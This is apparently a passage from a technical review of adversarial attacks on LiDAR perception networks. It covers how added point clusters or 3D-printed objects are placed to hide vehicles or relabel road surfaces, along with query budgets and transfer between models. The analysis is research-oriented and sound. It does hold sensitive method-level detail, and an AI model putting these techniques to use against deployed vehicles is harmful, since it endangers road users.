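A cluster behind a wall would be useless in practice because the laser would never reach it. The occlusion loss, L_occ, rules out such positions. For each cluster, the software takes the narrow pyramid of space that starts at the LiDAR and encloses the cluster. It then compares the distances of the points inside:

loss for cluster k = 10,000 × max(0, farthest cluster point − nearest other point)

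If the cluster's farthest point is 12 metres from the LiDAR and the nearest other point in the pyramid is at 12.5 metres, the loss is zero. If the other point is at 11.5 metres, the loss is 5,000. Even a one-centimetre overlap gives a loss of 100, far more than the shortfalls in the example above, so the term almost prohibits overlap.

The search must also avoid places underground or high in the air. Zhu and colleagues confine each cluster to a box, which in the tests on recorded scans was 2 metres high. To do this, they replace each coordinate x with an unrestricted variable p:

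x = (max − min)/2 · tanh(p) + (max + min)/2

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. If the height must lie between 0 and 2 metres, the formula becomes x = tanh(p) + 1, so p = 0 gives a height of 1 metre and every value of p gives a height inside the box. The alternative is to change the coordinate directly and clip it whenever it passes the limit. Carlini and Wagner found that a gradient search can get stuck this way, because once a value is well past the limit, changing it slightly doesn't change the clipped result, so the gradient is zero.

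### Allowing for placement errors

Someone who puts an object on a street will miss the calculated spot by some distance. Zhu and colleagues therefore add the gradient of the loss as the last term in the objective, to steer the search towards positions where a small miss raises the loss only slightly. Suppose two positions have the same loss, but moving away from the first raises it by 10 per metre and moving away from the second raises it by 1 per metre. An error of 10 centimetres then raises the loss by up to 1 at the first position and up to 0.1 at the second.

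Zhu and colleagues' formula adds a gradient to the loss, but a list of numbers can't be added to a single number, so they presumably mean the gradient's length. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which applies the same idea to images, writes the length explicitly. It also points out that following the gradient of this penalty requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so it estimates them with finite differences. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses a similar approximation. Zhu and colleagues explain how they estimate the gradient for the black-box attack but not how they handle second derivatives in the white-box one.

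The penalty on the slope may not achieve much, because the slope is zero at the bottom of any smooth minimum, however narrow. For example, x² and 100x² both have zero slope at x = 0, so the penalty would treat the two positions as equally good, even though moving 0.1 away raises the first function by 0.01 and the second by 1. The penalty can still steer the search away from steep regions, which may be enough if the search stops before it reaches a minimum.

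Zhu and colleagues found that the attack tolerated errors of up to 0.3 metres fairly well, with some loss of success on recorded scans. They did not test it without the gradient penalty, so something other than the penalty may explain the tolerance. The redrawn clusters are a plausible cause, since they already scatter points around each centre throughout the search. In the detector study, which used no gradient penalty, Zhu and colleagues found that shifting the clusters by up to 0.4 metres hardly changed the success rate.

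### Finding the positions with gradients

One iteration of the white-box search goes roughly as follows. The software draws new random clusters around the current centres and adds them to the recorded frames. It runs the model on the result and calculates the total loss. It then works backwards through the network to get the loss gradient for each p, and changes each p slightly in the direction that should lower the loss.

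Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, sets the step size. It keeps a running average of recent gradients and adjusts the step for each variable separately. The averaging helps because the clusters change at every iteration, which makes each gradient noisy. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam and plain gradient descent reached solutions of the same quality, but Adam was much faster.

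PointNet's structure limits how useful gradients are for positioning clusters. If none of a cluster's points sets the maximum in any channel, moving the cluster slightly changes neither L_seg nor L_sem, so both gradients are zero (leaving aside the alignment networks). Both are also zero if the cluster is in a different block from the parked car and the blocks really are independent, so the gradient of L_seg can't guide the cluster across the boundary.

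Xiang and colleagues started their clusters at critical points, which reduces the problem of clusters with no gradient. Zhu and colleagues do not say where their clusters started or how often one had no gradient. If many had none, that would help explain why the white-box attack was only slightly better than the black-box one, which uses differential evolution and can try distant positions without following a gradient.

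### What the clusters leave out

The occlusion loss, the box, the gradient penalty and the decision to ignore shape all address physical constraints, but the clusters are still a rough model of what a LiDAR records. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss the simplifications below, except for scanning errors, which they mention only as a weakness of attacks that need a specific shape.

The search simplifies by giving a cluster at most 10 points whether the LiDAR is near or far, while a real object returns many more from close up. Hau and colleagues counted the points on pedestrians in KITTI, and their figures allow a rough estimate for a disc 0.3 metres across, which has about a tenth of the area of a pedestrian's outline if the outline covers 0.7 square metres.

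| Distance from LiDAR | Average points on a pedestrian | Estimated points on the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 455 | 46 |
| 10–15 m | 207 | 21 |
| 15–20 m | 99 | 10 |
| 20–25 m | 62 | 6 |

On this estimate, the limit of 10 points is realistic beyond about 15 metres and too low at closer range. The figures apply only to a disc that squarely faces the 64-beam LiDAR used for KITTI. The mismatch at close range probably doesn't weaken the attack much, because extra points in the same place are likely to have similar features, and bigger clusters worked better against PIXOR. Still, with PointNet, any extra point could raise a channel that makes "vehicle" more likely.

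The arrangement of the points is also unrealistic. A LiDAR sends its beams at fixed angles, so the points on a flat board form rows across its surface. The points in a random cluster can be anywhere within its 0.3 metres. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating where each laser beam would hit the surface of their object. This makes their scans more realistic, but the calculation needs a definite shape, which Zhu and colleagues wanted to do without.

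Real objects also leave a gap in the scan behind them, where they block the laser. Hau and colleagues found such a gap behind 98.3% of 607 objects in KITTI scenes. Zhu and colleagues' formula only adds clusters to the scan, so the points that the object should have hidden are still there. Few points are affected in the search, since each beam that hits the object hides at most one point behind it, and five clusters of 10 points could hide at most 50. A real object at close range would hide more, which could help or hinder the attack. Losing a critical point on the parked car would lower part of the global feature, which added points alone cannot do, and might help the attack, but losing a point on the ground could make "ground" less likely.

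The clusters in the search float in the air, but a real object usually needs something to hold it up. In the physical tests, the pieces of cardboard were on poster stands, which can also reflect the laser.

Finally, the clusters have positions but no intensity (the strength of the laser echo). Zhu and colleagues describe each point by three coordinates and do not say whether their PointNet also received intensity. If it did not, the omission made no difference to their results. A piece of cardboard and a metal road sign in the same place could have different effects on a model that uses intensity, so position alone would not determine whether the attack works.

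## Searching for positions without gradients

The white-box attack uses the network's internals to calculate the semantic loss, move the clusters and penalise positions where the loss is steep. The black-box attack of Zhu and colleagues does all three using only the scores that the model returns. For the semantic loss, it compares the positions of influential points instead of hidden features. It moves the clusters by differential evolution instead of Adam, and estimates how steep the loss is by shifting positions slightly and running the model again. The segmentation loss stays the same because it needs only the scores, as does the occlusion loss, which doesn't involve the model.

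### Finding the influential points

The influential points come from a saliency map, which scores each point by how much it helps the model reach the right answer. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) estimated how much the loss would rise if a point were deleted. To make this differentiable, they moved the point towards the centre of the cloud (the median of the x, y and z coordinates) instead of deleting it, since a point there should reveal little about the object's shape. In over 95% of the pairs they tried, PointNet gave the same class whether they deleted 100 of a cloud's 1,024 points or moved them to the centre.

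The saliency score of point i is

sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ^(1+α)

where rᵢ is the point's distance from the centre, L is the model's loss, and α is a setting that Zheng and colleagues fixed at 1. (It has nothing to do with the α that weights the semantic loss.) A high score means that pulling the point inwards would make the model do worse.

The scores rank points, while the theory of critical points only identifies those that determine PointNet's global feature. On ModelNet40, removing the 200 highest-scoring points from each object cut PointNet's accuracy to 44.3%. The best strategy based on critical points alone cut it to 58.1%, and removing 200 random points left it at 87.7%.

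An attacker with access to gradients can compute the whole map in one backward pass through the network. Zhu and colleagues instead use finite differences, shifting points a small distance and recording the change in the loss. The invented example below moves two points outwards, one at a time, by 1 centimetre each.

| Point | Distance from centre | Loss before | Loss after | Estimated slope | Saliency score |
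|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 m | 1.0000 | 0.9980 | −0.20 per metre | 0.20 × 2² = 0.80 |
| Q | 5 m | 1.0000 | 0.9995 | −0.05 per metre | 0.05 × 5² = 1.25 |

Q gets the higher score even though the loss is a quarter as sensitive to it, because the formula gives more weight to points far from the centre. This makes sense for a chair, whose outer points define its shape, but less so for a block of street, where the median is probably an arbitrary spot near the ground. A car point that moves towards that spot may end up on the road or inside another object. Zhu and colleagues do not say which centre, loss or value of α they used for driving scenes, nor do they report checking that the highest-scoring points are the ones that matter in those scenes.

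### Comparing two scenes

The attack keeps the 100 points with the highest saliency scores and treats their coordinates as the features of the scene. It does the same for each reference scene, and then measures how far apart the two sets of points are:

L_sem = minₘ max_{a ∈ C} min_{b ∈ Cₘ} d(a, b)

C is the set of salient points in the attacked scene, Cₘ is the set in the m-th reference scene, and d is the ordinary distance between two points. The one-sided Hausdorff distance to a reference scene is the largest distance from any salient point in the attacked scene to its nearest salient point in that reference scene. The loss is the smallest Hausdorff distance over all the reference scenes.

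Suppose each scene is two-dimensional and has only three salient points. In the reference scene, they are at (2, 1), (6, 1) and (10, 7), in metres.

| Salient point in the attacked scene | Nearest salient point in the reference | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 m |
| (6, 1) | (6, 1) | 0 m |
| (10, 4) | (10, 7) | 3 m |

The Hausdorff distance is 3 metres. Only the worst-matched point counts, so bringing the first point into perfect agreement would not reduce the distance. If a second reference scene is 4.5 metres away, the loss is still 3.

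This measure is useful for vehicle hiding. A salient point on the parked car may have no counterpart in a reference scene without a car, so it raises the loss until it drops out of the top 100. Added clusters can push it out by taking over the channels in which the car's points used to set the maximum. The measure is less well suited to road surface changing. The reference scenes have vegetation ahead of the LiDAR, but the formula does not check whether the attacked scene has anything to match it, so the loss would be close to zero even if all 100 salient points sat beside a single reference point.

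Coordinates also don't capture how the network represents the points. A hedge and a car in the same place could have salient points in the same positions, and the loss would not distinguish the two scenes. The white-box attack could distinguish them because it compares the network's own features.

It is also unclear how much the semantic loss contributes to the total. Zhu and colleagues multiply it by 0.1, so a distance of 5 metres adds 0.5. If a parked car has 400 points and each falls short of the target label by 0.5, the segmentation loss adds 200. The semantic loss would then hardly matter until almost every point had flipped. However, they found that the attack worked worse without it, though they don't say whether they tested this on the white-box or the black-box version.

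### Differential evolution

*Differential Evolution* (Storn and Price, 1995) presents a search method designed for functions that may have no derivative. The method maintains a population of candidate solutions, combines them to make new ones, and keeps whichever do better. On SemanticKITTI, Zhu and colleagues used a population of 180 candidates, each a list of the fifteen coordinates that place all five clusters.

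The basic version of the algorithm starts with random candidates and then repeats three steps for each of them. The first is mutation, which takes three other candidates a, b and c and forms

v = a + F · (b − c)

where F is a fixed number, often 0.5. Suppose that a certain cluster lies at (4, 2, 0.5) in candidate a, at (7, 1, 0.9) in b and at (5, 3, 0.3) in c. The mutant puts it at (5, 1, 0.8). Early on, the candidates are far apart and b − c is large, so the search takes big steps. As they gather around good placements, the steps shrink without anyone having to set a schedule.

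Crossover then mixes the mutant with the current candidate, coordinate by coordinate. If the current candidate has the cluster at (8, 2, 0.6), and the first and third coordinates are randomly taken from the mutant, the result is (5, 2, 0.8). In the last step, selection, the software adds the clusters to the scans at the new positions, runs the model and calculates the loss. The new candidate replaces the current one if its loss is no higher. The search stops after a set number of rounds, called generations, or once the loss is low enough.

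Mutation can move a cluster several metres in one step, so the search doesn't get stuck where the gradient is zero. The starting population also helps. If the 45 by 45 metre search area lines up with nine of PointNet's blocks, the parked car lies in one of them, and the starting positions are uniformly random, the chance that at least one of a candidate's five clusters lands in the car's block is 1 − (8/9)⁵, or 45%. About 80 of the 180 candidates would then have some chance of affecting the car's labels from the start.

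The random clusters cause a difficulty that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss. A candidate's loss depends partly on the shapes the software randomly generates, so a mediocre placement can beat a better one by luck. If the software stores that loss and never recalculates it, the placement can survive for many generations. The final evaluation, with 100 new clusters at each position, would expose such a placement, and the average success of 82% suggests that the problem wasn't severe. The randomness also affects the gradient penalty. The attacker learns little about the slope by moving a cluster a centimetre if its shape changes at the same time, so both measurements presumably have to use the same shape.

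### Counting the queries

Each of these steps requires running the model. Zhu and colleagues do not report the total number of queries. It can only be estimated roughly, because they also omit the number of generations, the mutation and crossover settings, and the stopping rule.

Suppose that the block containing the parked car has 4,000 points. A saliency map needs one call to the model for the unchanged block and one for each shifted point, or 4,001 in all. The clusters change the scene, so each new placement needs a new map in each frame. With n points per block, T frames, a population of N and G generations, the total is

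G × N × T × (n + 1)

The table uses the population of 180 and the five frames per scene from the tests on SemanticKITTI. The 100 generations are an assumption.

| Task | Calculation | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| One saliency map | 4,000 + 1 | 4,001 |
| One placement in five frames | 5 × 4,001 | 20,005 |
| One generation | 180 × 20,005 | 3.6 million |
| 100 generations | 100 × 3.6 million | 360 million |
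| 100 generations without saliency maps | 100 × 180 × 5 | 90,000 |

The saliency maps account for nearly all of the calls. Using thirty frames, the most that Zhu and colleagues tried, would raise the total to about 2.2 billion. The gradient penalty could add even more, because estimating the slope of the total loss along fifteen coordinates takes fifteen extra evaluations per placement. If each of these includes new saliency maps, the original 360 million calls become 5.8 billion.

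These totals are too high to plausibly describe what they ran. Behley and colleagues' PointNet took about half a second for a scan of 50,000 points, so a block of 4,000 might take 0.04 seconds on similar hardware. At that speed, 360 million calls would take 167 days for a single scene, and the tests covered 20 scenes for each attack goal and five models. Running copies in parallel would shorten this, but Zhu and colleagues probably either used far fewer generations or did not recalculate every map.

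Much of the effort would also be wasted on PointNet. The global feature depends on at most 1,024 critical points, and a small enough shift of any other point changes only that point's own scores (ignoring the alignment networks). If the loss covers only the points on the parked car, well over half of the 4,000 shifts would leave the loss unchanged, and the attacker can't tell in advance which ones.

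An earlier attack on image classifiers gives a sense of how many model calls differential evolution needs by itself. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for a single pixel to change, described by two coordinates and three colour values, using only the class probabilities and no saliency map. They used a population of 400, set F to 0.5, left out crossover and stopped after at most 100 generations, or up to about 40,000 calls per attack. On one set of small photographs, changing one pixel could push 68% of the images into at least one of the nine wrong classes, but on average each image could be pushed into only about two of them.

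### What the attacker needs from the car

The attack is score-based because the segmentation loss compares class scores at every target point. The saliency map also needs scores, and would fail almost completely with only the final labels. Moving one point by a centimetre rarely changes any label, so nearly every estimated slope would be zero.

It doesn't matter much whether the scores come from before or after the softmax step. If z is a score and p is the corresponding probability, then

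ln p(vehicle) − ln p(ground) = z(vehicle) − z(ground)

An attacker who can read the probabilities can therefore recover exactly the differences that the segmentation loss uses.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain the same type of vehicle and read the output of its segmentation model. The attacker would also have to feed the altered scans directly into the software, because moving objects in front of the sensor can't shift a single laser point by a centimetre. If the software handles ten scans a second, the 90,000 calls without saliency maps would take two and a half hours, which is feasible, but the 360 million calls with them would take more than a year. Copying the software to faster computers would solve that problem, but the copy would include the network's parameters, so the attacker could use the white-box attack instead.

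In their experiments on object detectors, Zhu and colleagues treated the segmentation results as unavailable and inferred them from the detector's boxes, counting every point inside a box as foreground and every other point as background. The attack still hid most of the vehicles, so it may not always need the full set of scores. But they do not explain how they calculated the segmentation loss from boxes, and they had trained the detectors themselves.

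*Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (2024) argues that attacks that rely on a model's parameters or pre-softmax scores are hard to deploy in the real world, though this argument also supports the paper's own attack, which uses only predicted labels.

The attacker makes all the queries before the attack. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Demo*, describe working out the positions offline, so the attacker never has to touch the victim's car. But the positions fit the version of the model that the attacker queried, so a software update might make them useless. Neither study tests this.

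Score access is much more realistic for a developer testing its own model. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for such tests, connects to a model through a service that accepts scans and returns predictions, with a separate channel for gradients. Its black-box test, Square Attack, uses only the predictions. It alters the image-like version of the scan that the network receives, so the changes don't have to correspond to any object on a street.

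### Two other evolutionary searches

Urfei, Smirnov and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Clouds from LiDAR Sensors*, also attacked LiDAR segmentation with an evolutionary algorithm, but they optimized several objectives separately. Zhu and colleagues add their loss terms with fixed weights, so their search ends with one best placement. A multi-objective search keeps every solution that no other solution beats on every objective. Suppose attack A relabels 90% of the target points by moving points 5 centimetres, B relabels 60% with 1 centimetre of movement, and C relabels 50% with 3 centimetres. The search discards C, because B relabels more points with less movement, but keeps A and B for the user to choose between.

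Urfei and colleagues tried two ways of encoding the problem and tested them on KITTI scans with a modern segmentation network. They did not estimate gradients, so they did not need to shift points one by one. Attacks restricted to points within a limited volume were more effective, and changed the scan less, than attacks on arbitrary points from the whole scan. This gives some support for searching a restricted space, as Zhu and colleagues do with their fifteen coordinates. However, the attack manipulates points in the scan, so its success doesn't show that an object could produce the same changes.

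*LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) attacks detectors by searching for the shape of a small object to put next to a car, pedestrian or cyclist. Each candidate is a set of 5 to 40 points within 0.2 metres of the target. The software builds a solid object from the points, calculates where simulated laser beams would hit it, and gives the resulting scan to the detector. Such an object is more realistic than random clusters of points floating in the air, but the attacker has to 3D-print it.

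The search uses a genetic algorithm that encodes each coordinate as 32 binary digits. Candidates with higher fitness are more likely to reproduce. Crossover swaps the ends of two strings of digits, and mutation flips some digits at random. While the detector still recognises the target, the fitness is 1 − S, where S is the detector's confidence. Once the attack succeeds, extra terms reward points that lie close to the target and to each other, which makes the object smaller and less conspicuous. Detectors often report a confidence with each box, so an attacker may be able to get S more easily than scores for every point. But the fitness still uses S after the detector misses the target, and a finished product might not report a score for an object it has discarded.

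After each generation, simulated annealing tries small random changes to each candidate. Annealing normally accepts some changes that make a candidate worse, but fewer as a "temperature" falls, so the search can escape poor solutions early and settle later. The formula in Chen and colleagues multiplies by the temperature where the standard one divides, which would make the search accept more bad changes as it cools. This is presumably a misprint, but it makes the annealing's contribution hard to judge.

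The genetic algorithm runs a population of 20 for 1,000 generations, which takes 20,000 evaluations. The annealing could require far more. Cooling from a temperature of 300 to 1.4 by 2% at a time takes 266 steps, so if every candidate is annealed in every generation, the total is about 5.3 million evaluations.

Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in the correct label falls below its usual threshold, or if the detector gives a wrong label with confidence above that threshold. The table shows their success rates on KITTI for cars in the "easy" category, which are fully visible.

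| Points in the object | PointRCNN | PointPillars | PV-RCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 44% | 23% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 55% |
| 20 | 90% | 93% | 64% |
| 40 | 98% | 99% | 80% |

Cars in the "hard" category were easier to attack, probably because the LiDAR records fewer points on them. Success rates for these cars were 89% to 95% with ten points. The attack did worse on scans that Chen and colleagues had recorded themselves. With ten points, it succeeded against 67% of cyclists for PointRCNN, 52% for PointPillars and 40% for PV-RCNN++.

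Chen and colleagues also tried to stop the attack by deleting random points from the scan, but removing up to 1.7% of them made little difference. This is a weak test, because if each point has a 1.7% chance of deletion, all ten points of an adversarial object survive 84% of the time. Training the detectors on adversarial examples helped much more. When the researchers attacked the retrained detectors, the error rates were between 8% and 38%, depending on the detector and the difficulty of the target.

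The physical tests used printed objects no larger than 20 centimetres in any direction. The indoor tests compared the printed object with a flowerpot and a box of similar size.

| Object | PointRCNN | PointPillars | PV-RCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerpot | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Box | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Printed adversarial object | 90% | 90% | 75% |

The figures are the shares of scans misclassified, all multiples of 5%, so each object may have been tested on as few as 20 scans. Even so, the difference is large enough to show that an ordinary object doesn't confuse these detectors just by being in the scene. This doesn't contradict the claim of Zhu and colleagues that any shape will work, because nobody had searched for the best place to put the flowerpot or the box.

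Outdoors, Chen and colleagues put a printed object beside a bicycle, about 6.7 metres from the LiDAR. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time at distances from 6.3 to 7.3 metres, as long as the viewing angle stayed the same. At 6.7 to 6.9 metres, the success rate stayed above 80% for angles up to 6 degrees to either side. They attribute the sensitivity to angle to the object's shape, which appears quite different in the scan when the object turns. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour goes from 7.3 to 6.3 metres away in 0.12 seconds, about one scan for a LiDAR that makes ten a second.

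## Attacks that need less than the model's scores

Score-based searches need a number that improves gradually as the attack gets closer to working. An attacker who sees only the final labels doesn't have that number, and one who cannot query the target at all has even less information. Researchers have developed attacks for both cases and report high success rates against PointNet. But nearly all of their tests use networks that classify single objects, and the same methods may not work on a network that labels every point in a street scan.

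### Walking along a decision boundary

Boundary attacks, first used on images, start from a point cloud that the model already mislabels and move it towards the original, because small movements of an object's points rarely change its label. They stay close to the decision boundary, the surface between correctly labelled and mislabelled clouds, because small movements do change the label there.

Tao and colleagues brought this approach to point clouds with 3DHacker. The attack first mixes the original object, such as a chair, with an object of another class. It links each point to its ten nearest neighbours and describes each object as a sum of slow and fast waves over this network, much as a sound is a sum of low and high notes. 3DHacker mixes these waves instead of averaging the coordinates because the points have no fixed order, and averaging would lose the object's shape. The 32 slowest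 waves hold almost 90% of the energy and give the rough shape. The chair has a weight of 85% in the slow waves and the other object 80% in the fast ones, so the mixture still looks more or less like a chair. The attacker makes several mixtures and keeps the least distorted one that the model mislabels.

A binary search then finds the boundary. It queries the model with the cloud halfway between the mixture and the chair, and continues in whichever half contains the change of label. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.

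Next, the attacker needs to know which way the boundary faces. The software adds B small random movements v₁, …, v_B to the boundary cloud P, one at a time, and queries the model after each. If φ is 1 for a wrong label and −1 for the right one, the estimated direction is

(1/B) · Σ φ(P + vᵢ) · vᵢ

In an invented two-dimensional example, the movements (1, 0) and (0, −1) produce a wrong label, while (0, 1) and (−1, 0) keep the correct one. The formula gives (0.5, −0.5), so the wrong labels are down and to the right. The attack takes a step in that direction and runs another binary search towards the chair, which usually ends at a boundary point closer to the chair than the last one. If this stops helping, the attack adjusts the waves instead of the coordinates.

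Each estimate is crude because 3DHacker uses only 50 random movements per estimate, while a cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates. If the boundary were flat and the movements followed a normal distribution, the estimated direction would typically be about 84 degrees from the ideal one, compared with about 90 degrees for a random guess. The attack compensates by repeating the process for 200 rounds.

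Tao and colleagues attacked 250 objects from ModelNet40 and got a wrong label every time on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN (a network that links neighbouring points in a graph). The attack starts from a mislabelled cloud and only has to keep it mislabelled, so the size of the change is more informative than the success rate. On PointNet, the overall movement of the points averaged 0.86, compared with 0.94 for a score-based attack and 0.55 for the white-box attack of Xiang and colleagues.

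*Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, from an overlapping team, replaces the straight-line search with a search along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original cloud to the current boundary cloud. If the diameter has length d, a point on the semicircle is d · cos θ from the original, where θ is the angle at the original between the diameter and the line to that point. Any new boundary point found on the curve is therefore closer to the original than the current one, and a point at 30 degrees is 13% closer. This attack also succeeded every time on six networks, including PointNet, where the average change was 0.81.

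The newer attack reportedly needs 2,405 queries per object on PointNet, compared with 13,392 for the older search. The older figure is plausible, since 50 movements in each of 200 rounds already take 10,000 queries. The newer figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own settings of 30√t queries in round t, which add up to about 20,000 over 100 rounds.

Most of these queries are used to make the change smaller. With 30 rounds instead of 100, the newer attack still succeeded every time on PointNet, but the average change rose from 0.81 to 1.28. A smaller change is less useful to an attacker who puts cardboard beside a parked car, because passers-by can see the cardboard anyway.

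The query counts are also a poor guide to how many queries a labels-only version of Zhu and colleagues' attack would need. That attack searches over fifteen coordinates rather than 3,072. A segmentation model also returns a label for every point, so an attacker could roughly measure progress by counting the car points labelled ground, although that count would stay at zero until the first labels changed. None of the hard-label studies here tests this on a segmentation model.

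### From single objects to whole rooms

A boundary attack can also work on a scene with many objects. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Liu and Hu attacked models that take an indoor scan and a description, such as "the red chair in the middle of the room", and draw a box around the matching object. The attacker, who sees only the box, adds an object to the scan and tries to make the model draw its box around that object instead.

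The added object starts as a scan of a real item, such as a bag or a bin. The software finds the flat surface nearest to the described object and puts the item there, in line with the described object's centre. It then tries small random movements of the item's points. A movement counts as 1 if the model's box overlaps the desired one by more than 60%, and as −1 otherwise. Liu and Hu scale each step according to whether the latest movements worked more often than those of the round before, because plain averaging treats every movement equally.

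The same altered item has to work in many rooms, so it is optimised on about 200 scenes and tested on others. This resembles Zhu and colleagues' search for one set of positions that works in many frames. When the item was optimised on 100 scenes, the most accurate model still found 26% of the described objects under attack. With 200 scenes it found 16%, and using 300 hardly changed the result.

Liu and Hu tested seven models, none of them PointNet. When the described object was the only one of its kind in the room, the best model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 20.6%, and the other six ended between 12.6% and 19.3%. A box counted as accurate if it overlapped the right object by at least 25%. These figures don't measure how often a model chose the added object, which was the attacker's goal. The main results also don't separate the effect of altering the added object's points from the effect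 of placing it so close to the described object, which alone might confuse a model.

The attack uses 100 queries for each estimate and runs for 50 rounds. The total is 5,000 queries if each movement is tried in one scene, or a million if each is tried in all 200. Liu and Hu don't give the total, but they report that the optimisation took 9.4 hours.

### Why attacks on a substitute often fail

An attack on a substitute model pushes a point cloud just across the substitute's decision boundary, but the target model has a different boundary. The attack may also exploit a feature that only the substitute uses. This probably explains why the clusters that Xiang and colleagues computed on PointNet rarely fooled PointNet++.

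In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed saliency maps for several classifiers to find what different networks have in common, and marked the 200 most important points of each object. These points were largely the same across networks and lay on parts such as the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. An attack that damages the features corresponding to these parts should therefore be less specific to the substitute.

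Their method takes the features from a middle layer of the substitute and uses gradients to measure how much each one contributes to the decision. The attack then minimises

−L_cls + α · (G ⊙ A) + β · L_CD

L_cls is the substitute's classification loss, A is the list of features, G is their importance, and L_CD measures how far the altered cloud is from the original. The symbol ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its importance. The middle term reduces the features that matter most. Pang and colleagues found that the second of DGCNN's four convolutional layers worked best. They suggest that the first layer's features do not yet capture what distinguishes the classes, while those of the later layers are too specific to the substitute.

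The table compares this method with Xiang and colleagues' attack on ModelNet40. An attack succeeds if it makes the model predict any wrong class, and it can move each point by at most 0.18 in each coordinate.

| Substitute | Target | Xiang and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | PointNet++ | 8.4% | 72.6% |
| PointNet | DGCNN | 6.8% | 39.3% |
| PointNet++ | PointNet | 6.8% | 17.6% |
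| PointNet++ | DGCNN | 11.2% | 25.3% |
| DGCNN | PointNet | 9.2% | 29.3% |
| DGCNN | PointNet++ | 11.2% | 70.1% |

The feature term accounts for nearly all of the gain. Without it, attacks computed on PointNet fooled PointNet++ only 11.6% of the time.

PointNet works well as a substitute model for creating attacks, but it is hard to attack. This may be because it mostly ignores how neighbouring points are arranged, which the other networks use, so disrupting that arrangement may leave PointNet's maximum values intact. Allowing points to move by up to 0.45 raised the success rate against PointNet, but only to between 36.6% and 39.0%.

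On ScanObjectNN, a set of scans of real objects, the attack's success rate against DGCNN was higher, at 58.3%. Pang and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the target models' poor performance on this dataset, not to a stronger attack. They leave segmentation to future work and note that segmentation models rely more on local structure.

### Generating new shapes without a target

NoPain, the attack by Li and colleagues that needs no substitute classifier, avoids the problem of fitting one model too closely. Once it has found two kinds of shape whose features lie on either side of a jump, it blends them:

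new features = λ₁ · (features of shape 1) + λ₂ · (features of shape 2)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ add to 1. A decoder turns the blend into a point cloud, with no further optimisation. Each cloud takes about 0.03 seconds, while the other attacks in the comparison take 6 to 52 seconds.

The table shows how often the clouds fooled each classifier. The two figures for NoPain come from versions with different encoders and decoders. The older attacks used PointNet++ as their substitute model.

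| Target | NoPain, ModelNet40 | Older attacks, ModelNet40 | NoPain, ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 97.7%, 100% | 13.0–54.5% | 65.2%, 71.1% |
| DGCNN | 88.6%, 88.7% | 22.3–67.3% | 61.8%, 75.0% |
| PointConv | 72.2%, 82.8% | 15.0–69.5% | 62.5%, 63.3% |

PointNet is the easiest target for NoPain on ModelNet40, although Pang and colleagues found it the hardest to attack. Part of the difference may arise because every NoPain cloud passes through an encoder and a decoder. These probably leave traces even on an unaltered shape, and PointNet might be sensitive to them. The comparison has no control for this. A cloud that blends two classes may also be ambiguous to a person, in which case the classifier's answer is not clearly a mistake. However, Li and colleagues report that NoPain's clouds stay about as close to the originals as those of most other attacks.

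Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, also generate clouds instead of optimising them against a classifier. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step, so it can turn pure noise into a realistic shape. In this attack, the features of an object from another class guide the steps while a distance penalty keeps the cloud close to the original, so a chair might end up with faint traces of an aeroplane.

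On ModelNet40, the attack fooled PointNet 94.2% of the time, and PointNet++, CurveNet and PointConv 86% to 87% of the time. A one-step gradient attack computed on PointNet fooled the last three 68% to 76% of the time. These rates are far above the transfer rates for Xiang and colleagues' attack, perhaps because the one-step attack could move points by up to 0.32. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the permitted changes are similar.

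It is unclear what access the diffusion attack needs. Zhao and colleagues write that it uses no information from the attacked model, but they also describe querying a model to make the added points more effective. The loss they give for that step contains only distances between point clouds, so at least the formulas do not depend on the target's output.

### Transfer between networks that segment streets

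These classification results can't show whether an attack on one segmentation network would work on another. The indoor tests by Xu and colleagues are more relevant, because changes computed on one network also worsened another's results. For driving scans, *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between CENet and RangeNet++. Both networks work on range images, whose pixels store distances.

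The attack generates a whole scan. A diffusion model takes a SemanticKITTI label map, which shows where the road, cars and buildings should be, and turns noise into a matching range image in 50 steps. During the second half of the process, the attack also adjusts the image slightly after each step to increase CENet's segmentation loss. Running the model again from the same noise without these adjustments gives a clean scan for comparison.

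Bouras and colleagues compared this with two attacks that change the finished clean scan by a limited amount at each pixel. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, while SegPGD, which is designed for segmentation, takes 20. The drops in the table are relative to each network's mIoU on the clean scans.

| Attack on CENet | mIoU drop, CENet | mIoU drop, RangeNet++ | Car IoU, RangeNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|
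| None | – | – | 68.5% |
| Diffusion, medium strength | 46.8% | 40.1% | 31.3% |
| Diffusion, high strength | 64.2% | 58.4% | 16.6% |
| SegPGD, limit 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 67.4% |
| SegPGD, limit 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| FGSM, limit 0.016 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 53.2% |

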